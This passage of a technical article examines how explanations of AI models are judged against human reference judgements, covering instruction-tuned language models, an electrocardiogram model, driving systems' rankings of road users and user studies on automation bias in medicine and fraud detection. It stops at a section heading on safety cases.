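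Training for approval does not always make explanations less faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared three sizes of a language model before and after training to follow instructions. They altered words in a question, then restored the model's original internal activity one piece at a time and measured how much each piece brought back the original answer and explanation. A high score means the answer and explanation depended on the same parts of the network. On commonsense questions, the instruction-tuned versions scored higher at every size, and the middle-sized model's score rose from 18 to 39 out of 100. The tuned versions' explanations were also more plausible.

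That result counts against any simple rule that approval and faithfulness diverge. But an answer and an explanation can depend on the same internal activity even if the explanation misstates how the model used it. Another measure in the study, based on Shapley values, fell from 40 to 15 for the largest model after tuning. Researchers are still examining the measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for checking how reliable they are for step-by-step reasoning.

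Training can directly reward a model for giving the expected reasons. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way to interpret electrocardiograms. First, a general-purpose language model wrote 30,000 interpretations, following a procedure from a textbook. From a subset of these, it extracted up to three key phrases for each of six steps. During reinforcement learning, the electrocardiogram model earned rewards for repeating those phrases at the right step, as well as for the correct diagnosis and format. If a step had three key phrases and the model's text contained two, that step scored 2/3.

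The reward raised diagnostic accuracy from 79.3 to 80.3 and the score for evidence-based reasoning from 78.1 to 79.1. The same language model wrote the training texts, chose the phrases and graded these results, although the researchers had a second model repeat the grading. Four cardiologists rated the reasoning on 100 cases at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the strongest earlier system.

The cardiologists' ratings are useful evidence that the reports are medically sound. The main experiments do not test whether the written findings produced the diagnosis, and the model would have earned the same reward for a correct phrase that played no part in its diagnosis. The researchers could test this by lengthening the QRS complex in a recording and checking whether the diagnosis and the stated reason change together. They could also alter one written finding before the model gives its diagnosis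 and see whether the diagnosis changes to match.

### What to ask the developer for

An assessor should begin with the complete training objective, including any term that compares explanations with human markings, that term's weight, and the source of the markings. For a language model, the assessor also needs to know whether the people or programs that rewarded it saw its explanations. A developer can also optimise for agreement through selection, by training 20 versions and submitting the one with the highest agreement score, even if the training loss doesn't include agreement.

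The raters who supply the final reference should not have taken part in the training. Suppose the outlines drawn by radiologists from two groups typically overlap by 0.60, and a tuned network's heat maps overlap by 0.75 with those of the group that trained it but by 0.50 with those of the other. The network has probably learned the first group's habits. But new raters cannot reveal every kind of tuning. If both groups outline the same lung, a map trained to cover the lung will match both. Testing on new images can also fail to reveal tuning, since Baniecki and colleagues' tuning carried over to 234 images that it had not used. For written explanations, the grader should likewise not be the model that wrote the training examples.

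The most informative scores to request are those from before and after the tuning, on the same cases and with the same explanation method. The developer should report each agreement score alongside accuracy at a new site and the result of a removal test. If all three improve, the tuning has probably made the model rely on better evidence. If only agreement improves, the earlier score is the fairer one to use. Comparing the tuned model with one trained the same way on random markings shows whether the human markings made any difference. If the untuned version no longer exists, the developer can recreate it by retraining with the penalty weight set to zero.

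## Judging driving systems by how they rank road users

Mersha and colleagues recommend strict agreement scores for several fields, including driving. The inputs are the things around the car, such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. An explanation ranks them by their effect on the planned path, and drivers supply the reference ranking by ordering the same objects or picking out the important ones.

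A road user's importance can change within a second, whereas a patient's age and blood pressure stay the same while a doctor ranks them. A single image does not show whether a pedestrian is walking into the road or away from it. In *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019) trained a program to predict which road users people would mark as important at junctions. Its average precision was 37% when given a single image and 69% when also given the preceding second of video.

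The ranking also depends on the planned route. Pedestrians on the crossing to the right matter to a car turning right, but hardly at all to one turning left. When Gao and colleagues also gave the program the route, its score rose by about 9 points on turns and 2 on straight stretches.

Drivers also differ in their judgements. In *Rank2Tell*, Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had five people grade the same objects as high, medium or low in importance, or leave them unmarked. All five agreed in 28% of the cases where the most common grade was high, but in fewer than 1% of those where it was low.

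### How researchers collect drivers' judgements

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, recruited 188 people with US driving licences and showed them 13-second clips of simulated traffic from above. At least five people watched each of the 409 clips. The participants imagined taking control of the car when the clip ended, and drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch to drive safely. An object counted as important if at least three people marked it and as unimportant if no more than one did. The researchers ignored objects that exactly two people marked.

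This produces a set of important objects, not a ranking. Only 45 of the 642 important objects were pedestrians, so a system could rank pedestrians badly and still score well overall. The view from above may also show things a driver could not see, such as a cyclist behind a lorry.

Other teams rely on a few experienced drivers for their labels. In *On-Road Object Importance Estimation* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one driver labelled real footage, a second checked the labels, and a third joined the discussion if the first two could not agree. This catches careless mistakes, but the final labels do not show where reasonable drivers disagreed.

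In *IDD-X* (Parikh, Saluja and colleagues, 2024), experienced drivers also labelled dense traffic around Hyderabad. About a quarter of the important objects were in the rear view, which many datasets leave out. But the researchers selected only moments when the driver slowed down or changed course because of something on the road, so a hazard that the driver watched without reacting would be missing.

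| Source of the standard | What people see | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: at least five drivers per clip | Simulated traffic from above | Objects they would watch |
| Sachdeva and colleagues: five annotators | Real junctions, with only the past four seconds visible | A grade for each object every 0.4 seconds |
| Nan and colleagues: one driver, with checks | Real traffic from the driver's position | Important or unimportant |
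| Parikh and colleagues: experienced drivers | Real traffic, front and rear | Objects that influenced the driver, with a reason |

Other researchers judge systems against recordings of drivers' gaze. Gao and colleagues describe the DR(eye)VE collection, which contains 555,000 video frames from drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses. Most of it shows driving on straight roads, where there are few road users to rank. Gao and colleagues also object that drivers look at billboards and can look at only one thing at a time. Gupta and colleagues add that drivers notice some hazards in their peripheral vision and miss others through distraction or inexperience. A system that correctly ranked a cyclist first would lose points if the recorded driver hadn't looked at the cyclist.

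### What drivers watch and what changes the plan

Gupta and colleagues compared several rankings with their drivers' markings. One used the attention weights of PlanT, a driving system. Another came from removing each vehicle from the input to a different driving system and measuring how far that system's planned path moved. A third used no model and put the nearest objects first.

| Ranking | Average precision |
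|---|---|
| All objects equal | 0.159 |
| Effect of removing each vehicle | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Nearness, no model | 0.630 |
| Removal combined with simulated sudden movements | 0.710 |

Ranking by nearness matched the drivers' markings better than PlanT's attention or the removal ranking did. The combined method did best because it also checked whether a vehicle would become dangerous if it suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes. A faithful explanation of the current plan can score poorly against drivers' markings, because drivers watch for what might happen next, while a removal test measures what affects the current plan.

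Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car that stops at a junction to give way to another. In their simulation, its presence did not change the other car's planned path, yet people had labelled a car in that situation as important. They consider the measured effect more accurate than the human label. It is more accurate as a measure of what influenced the plan, but a careful driver would still watch the waiting car in case it pulled out.

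### A tennis racket in first place

*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applied a removal test to Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model. Such models combine camera images with a language model to plan a path. For each of 210 real street scenes, software detected the objects in the front-camera image. An image editor then erased one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background.

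Alpamayo 1 produces several possible paths for each picture. The researchers averaged the paths for the original picture and for each edited version, then measured the mean distance between the original's average path and each edited version's. They ranked the objects by this distance and ran the model three times with different random seeds.

| Object | Scenes in which it came first | Share of scenes | Share of all such objects that came first |
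|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 78 | 37.1% | 5.0% |
| Person | 48 | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| Traffic light | 41 | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Truck | 30 | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| Bus | 9 | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Tennis racket | 1 | 0.5% | 100% |

The totals look reasonable, but many of the individual rankings do not. In one scene, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above another who was stepping into the car's path. In another, a ball-shaped fixture at the roadside ranked above a person crossing. Panda and colleagues say that such cases "seem to be the rule, not the exception". Their assessment is their own judgement, not an agreement score, because they did not collect human rankings.

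The rankings were also unstable. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank across the three seeds, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. The scenes had about 14 objects on average, so if the rankings were unrelated, fewer than 1% of objects would keep the same rank in all three runs. The order therefore carries some information, but an agreement score from a single run could change considerably with another seed.

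Even if removing an object had a large, repeatable effect, that would not show that the model used the object well. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's path in 49.3% of cases, about what small random changes to the path might produce. Among the objects with the largest effects, the size of the effect was almost unrelated to whether the path got better or worse.

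### Whether the fault is in the model or the test

The tennis racket result may be due to a real fault in Alpamayo 1, another change the editor made to the picture, random variation, or the detection software mistaking another object for a racket. It was the only racket in the dataset, so the rankings are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

An analyst should first measure how much the plan varies when nothing relevant changes. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this for PlanT 2.0, a newer version of PlanT, by listing the same objects in a different order. In 99% of cases, the planned speed changed by no more than 2.0 metres per second and the path by no more than 1.5 metres. They then scored each object by the larger of two ratios:

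relevance = max(change in speed / 2.0, change in path / 1.5)

An object counts as relevant only if its score is above 1. If removing a cyclist changes the speed by 3 metres per second and the path by 0.3 metres, the score is 1.5, so the cyclist is relevant. These limits apply only to PlanT 2.0. In Alpamayo 1, removing a car moved the mean path by 0.35 metres on average. To set limits for that model, the analyst would need to run the model on the unedited pictures with many seeds and measure how much the path varies.

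Next, the analyst can erase a patch of empty road or wall the same size as the object. If the plan changes just as much, the edit itself is probably responsible, rather than the object's absence. Panda and colleagues report no such control. It matters because their top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for second-ranked objects. Large objects may rank higher because they are close to the car, or because erasing them alters more of the picture. The researchers also blanked out the other cameras and supplied only one still image, so the analyst should repeat the test with the model's full input.

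Removing one object at a time can miss objects that have the same effect, as with the credit penalty that either of two factors could trigger. In an example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, a car waiting to turn left has to give way to two approaching cars, so removing only one of them changes nothing. The researchers instead start with an empty road and add one object at a time, which shows that each approaching car is enough to make the turning car wait.

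Finally, the analyst can place the racket in other scenes. If the plan changes each time, and similar edits without a racket don't change it, the model is probably at fault.

Gupta and colleagues found an odd result of this kind, in which removing a truck made a driving system plan to slow down. They attributed it to an error by the driving system and suggested using such cases to find its weaknesses. But they removed the truck by deleting the laser-scanner points inside its outline, which may have left an unnatural gap in the road behind it. A control removal would help rule out the gap as the cause.

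With these precautions, a removal test can also check other explanations. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared PlanT 2.0's attention with their relevance scores in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. One attention method, at its most sensitive setting, found 98% of the relevant objects on single-lane straight roads with one relevant object per scene. When a scene had two, it found only about half. At one junction, attention highlighted the car directly ahead, which was leaving the junction, and missed another car crossing the planned path. Many people would still accept the car ahead as a sensible answer.

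### One child among five road users

Suppose drivers rank five objects in a street scene, and two systems produce explanation rankings for it.

| Rank | Drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child about to step out | Braking car ahead | Parked van |
| 2 | Braking car ahead | Cyclist | Child about to step out |
| 3 | Cyclist | Oncoming car | Braking car ahead |
| 4 | Oncoming car | Parked van | Cyclist |
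| 5 | Parked van | Child about to step out | Oncoming car |

System A puts four of the five objects in the same order as the drivers but ranks the child last. The child is four places off and each of the others is one place off, so the squared rank differences sum to 16 + 4 = 20. Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/120 = 0. Two of the drivers' top three are also in System A's top three, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3.

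System B's only mistake is to rank a harmless parked van first. Its Spearman correlation is also 0 and its top-3 overlap is 2/3 again, so neither score distinguishes this mistake from overlooking a child.

Averaging almost completely hides the error. If System A has a correlation of 0.9 in each of 99 other scenes, its mean over all 100 is 0.891.

### Weighting errors by the harm they could cause

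A harm-weighted score gives more weight to errors about objects that could be involved in serious accidents. Sachdeva and colleagues used a related idea to train a program that predicts human importance grades. They increased the penalty when it underrated an object, but not when it overrated one. The same principle can be used to score an explanation:

cost = sum of (harm weight × number of places the object is ranked too low)

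Suppose the weights are 10 for the child, 4 each for the braking car and the cyclist, 2 for the oncoming car and 0 for the van. System A ranks only the child too low, by four places, so its penalty is 10 × 4 = 40. System B ranks everything except the van one place too low, so its penalty is 10 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20. System A's penalty is nearly as large as the 48 for completely reversing the drivers' order.

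*RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that identify hazards in simulated traffic, and penalised mistakes more heavily as the car approached the danger. An error in the last frame has a weight of 1, and an error one frame earlier has a weight of about 0.37.

The weights are still a matter of judgement, since a parked van might need a weight above 0 if it could hide another child. The team should set the weights in advance, like the rest of the metric, and report separately how many scenes had a high-harm object outside the top three. Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation ranks the right objects first, but the car might still fail to brake.

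### Testing the manoeuvre itself

The team can use a simulator to test whether the car brakes, without relying on an explanation's ranking of road users. They can have the child step out at different moments and distances, then record the car's speed, how close it comes and whether it hits the child.

If System A's ranking came from a removal test, the child may be last because the car was already slowing for the vehicle ahead. The team could check this by removing the other road users and running the scene with only the child. If the car slows down, the braking vehicle had hidden the child's effect. If it drives on as she steps out, the system has a dangerous fault.

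Kung and colleagues use a manoeuvre test to judge how well a program identifies hazards. They hide every object that the program has not identified as a hazard, let a separate driving system plan a path, and measure how close the car comes to the real hazard. If the car stays 4 metres away with every object visible but comes as close as 1 metre with only the identified objects visible, their Influenced Ratio is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. A ratio of 0 would mean that hiding the other objects made no difference to the distance.

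Other tests score whole journeys. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports adding a signal about collision risk to a driving system. The system's driving score in simulation, which reflects both progress along the route and infractions, rose by 14%. Further training without the signal brought almost no improvement. The score is direct evidence about the driving and does not depend on whether the system ranked road users as people would.

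### Whether matching drivers predicts safer driving

To test the safety claim, researchers would measure how closely several driving systems' rankings of road users match drivers' rankings, run the systems on the same simulated routes, and check whether those with higher agreement have fewer collisions. None of the driving studies above made this comparison, so they provide no direct evidence that closer agreement predicts safer driving.

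The closest evidence comes from Kung and colleagues, who compared how often ten methods identified the true hazard with how often the car then crashed. The table shows five of these methods. In yielding scenes the car must give way to a moving road user, and in obstacle scenes it must avoid something stationary.

| Method | Hazard found, yielding | Collisions, yielding | Hazard found, obstacle | Collisions, obstacle |
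|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, predicts collisions from video | 19.7% | 0.8% | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| RRL, predicts collisions from video | 15.4% | 1.2% | 19.0% | 54.3% |
| MANTRA, predicts road users' paths | 62.1% | 9.3% | 71.8% | 56.7% |
| Everything within 10 metres | 69.1% | 6.2% | 88.5% | 26.4% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 7.7% | 50.3% | 48.1% |

In yielding scenes, DSA and RRL found the hazard much less often than most other methods but had by far the fewest collisions. Across all ten methods, those that found the hazard more often had slightly more collisions (Spearman correlation about 0.3), though with so few methods this could easily be chance. Timing is a likely reason, since, according to Kung and colleagues, methods like MANTRA often recognised a hazard only when it was close, too late for the car to react, while methods that used video could recognise it earlier. DSA and RRL also raised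 fewer false alarms than the others in these scenes.

Identifying the right hazard still matters. When the driving system saw only the true hazard, it crashed in 0.4% of yielding scenes, compared with 7.7% when it saw randomly chosen objects. But the usual measure of how often a method finds the hazard predicted collisions poorly, even though it compared the method's choices with the actual hazard in each scripted scene. Drivers' opinions about what matters are a less direct standard, so high agreement with them gives even less reason to expect fewer collisions.

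Some evidence suggests that human judgements of importance contain useful information. Gao and colleagues used predicted importance to weight road users in a program that predicts braking, and its average precision rose by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But the program predicted when human drivers had braked in recorded videos, not whether braking prevented a collision. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which driving systems performed better after being trained to give less weight to unimportant objects. That work supports using importance in training, but does not show that an agreement score can identify the safer of two finished systems.

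## Measuring the decisions people make with the explanation

A driving system acts on its own output, so testers can measure what the car does. In medicine and finance, a doctor or analyst usually reads the model's output and makes the final decision. To test whether explanations improve those decisions, researchers need a separate experiment that records what people decide with and without an explanation.

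### How to run the comparison

The most useful comparison is between people who see the model's prediction alone and people who see the same prediction with an explanation. Comparing people who see both with people who have no AI can't separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. Accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction, and the further 0.8-point rise with the heat map was not statistically significant.

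The cases also have to include wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice and reports this as a limitation. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy.

Suppose doctors judge 100 yes-or-no cases and the model is right on 80 of them.

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
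|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Predictions accepted overall | 78% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by 2 points, even though the doctors catch only 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. If they behaved the same way at a hospital where the model was right on only 60 cases in 100, their accuracy would fall from 71% to 65%. Overall accuracy depends on how many wrong predictions the experimenters include, so they should report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions.

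The doctors in this example show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sun uses the related term overreliance, which also covers handing the AI a decision it should not make.

Studies also need to measure decision time and confidence separately, because a quicker decision may be efficient or careless, and extra confidence helps only when the decision is right.

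### Fraud analysts and eight versions of SHAP

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, run at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from real card transactions and from four public datasets on loans, income and maternal health.

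For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could inspect the raw data. The explanation was a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest SHAP shares, along with short written reasons such as a high value for age. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

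The researchers tested eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for an input when calculating the prediction without it. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
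|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The input's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from other cases, kept together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from other cases, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

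No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the version that uses similar cases, the 95% interval for the odds ratio for accuracy runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range corresponds to between 73% and 85% with one.

Participants' confidence clearly rose with three of the versions, with odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58. If participants would otherwise have felt strongly confident about 40% of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%.

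Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this combination a severe risk of automation bias. They did not report how often people accepted wrong scores with and without explanations, so it is a warning sign rather than a direct measurement of the bias. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have followed the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model.

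The researchers also checked whether standard explanation metrics predicted people's responses. These metrics included removal and insertion tests, stability under small changes, and concentration on a few inputs. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and more concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version in the last row of the table had the best insertion score and the most concentrated explanations, yet people found it confusing. Replacing missing inputs with zero gave the best removal score and the lowest clarity.

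Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping such metrics for debugging and testing the effect on users separately.

The experiment did not include a reference ranking, so it cannot show whether explanations that agree with people lead to better decisions. Testing this requires an agreement score for each case as well as people's decisions.

### Agreement scores and alert processing

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, measured both. In alert processing, a model flags a case and a person, such as a fraud investigator, decides whether the alert is genuine. The participants were students, and the alerts came from public data on incomes and school grades.

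In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They judged each alert first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. The mental effort they reported hardly differed either.

For the second experiment, the researchers used a model that predicts mathematics grades from 13 inputs. They first asked 20 other students whether each input made the predicted result more likely, less likely or neither. They then gave each alert an agreement score by comparing these answers with the SHAP values, using a rank correlation that gives most weight to the strongest effects in either direction.

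The main test had 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students. Half of the alerts came with SHAP for one group and without it for the other, and the groups swapped for the remaining alerts. A regression then estimated three effects on the log-odds of a correct decision:

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing SHAP | 0.12 | −0.71 to 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between SHAP and intuition | −7.17 | −13.47 to −0.87 | 0.026 |
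| Extra effect of SHAP when agreement is higher | 0.70 | −1.98 to 3.38 | 0.61 |

People tended to do worse on alerts where SHAP matched intuition. An alert with an agreement score 0.1 higher had about half the odds of a correct decision. But the pattern was nearly the same whether or not people saw the explanation, so it reflects differences between the alerts more than the effect of SHAP. Some false alarms may have misled both the model and the students.

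The result also isn't significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.005, which they set low because they ran several tests. Agreement varied only between alerts, and there were just 14, so one or two unusual alerts could have produced the pattern.

The last row tests the safety claim more directly. If explanations help more when they match people's reasoning, the estimate should be clearly above zero. For an alert with 0.1 more agreement, the estimated benefit of seeing SHAP is 1.07 times as large, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.40. The experiment therefore found no evidence that agreement makes explanations more useful, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

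SHAP did affect how participants reasoned. In one case, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP mentioned a student's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see it. After the first experiment, groups of participants wrote that they took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and adjusted the model's confidence score when an explanation seemed wrong. Agreement can therefore increase trust in a prediction without making people better at telling whether it is right.

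### What clinicians accept and whether they should

Clinicians also respond well to explanations that fit how they think. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP or no explanation. Higher acceptance went with higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability. All four measure how clinicians received the advice, and more acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right.

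How an explanation is presented may matter more than the reasons it gives. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method among medical students and members of the public. People trusted the simpler method more and found it easier to understand, but much of that preference seems to have come from its use of text instead of a chart. A developer could therefore raise acceptance by rewriting a SHAP chart as a sentence, without changing the model or the ranking.

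Orlowska reports acceptance and correctness together in a thesis on whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients. Clinicians who saw explained predictions followed them 86% of the time, although only 50% were correct. They therefore followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong predictions, or 72%, even if they followed every correct one. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the overreliance came from the explanations.

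People can also read an explanation correctly without making a better decision. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026), 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians interpreted SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the version of the tool with SHAP. The study's main outcomes were correct interpretation and self-reported understanding, not the accuracy of the clinicians' diagnoses.

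Interviews help explain why agreement is persuasive. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and 12 said that a match with their own reasoning fosters trust. One preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a cardiovascular clinician praised SHAP for ranking first the blood marker the clinician would have guessed.

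Rahman and colleagues showed their participants two patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, only one method identified the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. The clinicians were not very concerned about such conflicts as long as the alert was accurate, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But at the bedside, clinicians don't know in advance which alerts are accurate. Because every alert in the exercise was correct, the interviews cannot show whether a familiar explanation would lead clinicians to accept a false alert.

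### Predictions that researchers made wrong on purpose

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested that situation with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. They diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with it.

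Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* puts clinicians' accuracy without AI at about 73%. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points. The figure for explained biased predictions comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

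| | Prediction only | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heat maps made the fault visible, but clinicians who saw them still did far worse than with no AI. The maps recovered at most about 2 of the 11 points lost. An agreement score could have revealed the fault before release, because the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, but the trial is evidence against relying on clinicians to notice it themselves.

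Written explanations can increase the harm for people with less expertise. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, researchers asked non-experts whether a mole was cancerous and asked primary care doctors to do a harder task, listing the possible skin diseases. Some participants saw only a prediction, while others also saw reasons written by a language model.

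Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong AI predictions cut the non-experts' accuracy by 14.6% without written reasons and by 21.1% with them. When the AI was right, written reasons produced the largest gain, 13.4%. The explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and often made them more confident in a wrong answer.

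The doctors were harder to mislead. Written reasons did not make them significantly more or less accurate than seeing the prediction alone did, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Higher confidence is therefore not always a sign of automation bias. Experimenters can tell whether it is by comparing confidence in right and wrong decisions.

### Whether more accurate explanations improve understanding

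Some of these failures might come from inaccurate explanations, in which case more faithful explanations should help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and an artificial task in which the researchers controlled how accurate the explanation was.

Participants saw curves with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs. A simulated AI labelled each curve A if it contained the peak and B if it contained the valley. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that determined the label but did not show the label itself. For some groups, the researchers shifted the map so that it covered only some of that part. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for 20 more.

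| Share of the heat map in the right place | AI's labels predicted correctly | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned little from maps that were 70% correct or worse. The difference in results between maps that were 100% correct and maps that were 85% correct could be due to chance. The experiment suggests that large errors in an explanation matter, but it doesn't show whether a small improvement in faithfulness would help anyone.

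Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, and 11 of those 23 could not name the pattern. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Of those with the least accurate maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct maps. Survey questions about whether an explanation was helpful or clear can easily miss the difference between perceived and actual understanding.

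The task measured whether people could predict the AI but did not test whether they could decide when to trust it. The simulated AI was also always right, so a map faithful to the AI also marked the right evidence for the task. Baer and colleagues leave to future research the question of how users respond to an explanation that marks the right evidence for the task but misdescribes the model.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

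Defenders of familiar explanations can reply that people need to recognise good reasons before they can notice bad ones. A radiologist who knows where pneumonia appears can question a heat map that highlights the shoulder, but may not know how to judge an unfamiliar statistical pattern. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying theory that explanations give doctors context and so help them reject unsafe recommendations.

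*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, along with an AI's answers. It recorded separately how often people agreed with the AI when its answer was correct and how often they reached the correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
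|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would have done better by copying every one. People given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They caught more of its mistakes and accepted more of its correct answers than people who saw only the answers. Automation bias cannot explain that result, although people with explanations still missed more than half of the mistakes.

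The benefit may not extend to explanation rankings, because a ranking that puts blood pressure above age, for example, contains no argument to check. A reader can check each step of a written argument about an LSAT question against the text, since the question contains everything needed to answer it.

Explanations seem to help most when people can see signs of a mistake in them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce overreliance. This supports the earlier argument that explanations should be more plausible when the answer is correct than when it is wrong.

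Researchers could test the reply directly by scoring each explanation for agreement and comparing how often people catch wrong predictions with and without the explanation. If the reply is right, explanations with low agreement should help people catch more mistakes. Those with high agreement may have the opposite effect, so the overall benefit depends on how many of the model's mistakes come with each kind. The test also needs correct predictions with unfamiliar explanations, because the scepticism that helps people catch mistakes could also lead them to reject correct predictions.

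Such a test needs many wrong predictions. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of mistakes people catch, researchers need about 385 judgements of wrong predictions in each condition, and more if the same people judge several cases. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that requires about 3,850 ordinary cases per condition. Researchers can save time by including extra mistakes, but participants may notice how often the model fails and check its predictions more carefully than they would at work.

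## Deciding what the score may count for in an approval

Agreement scores, removal tests and user studies measure different things, so whoever approves a system needs a way to combine them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They break that overall claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. If a piece of evidence is weak, the assessor can see which claims it leaves unsupported.

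### Where the agreement score fits

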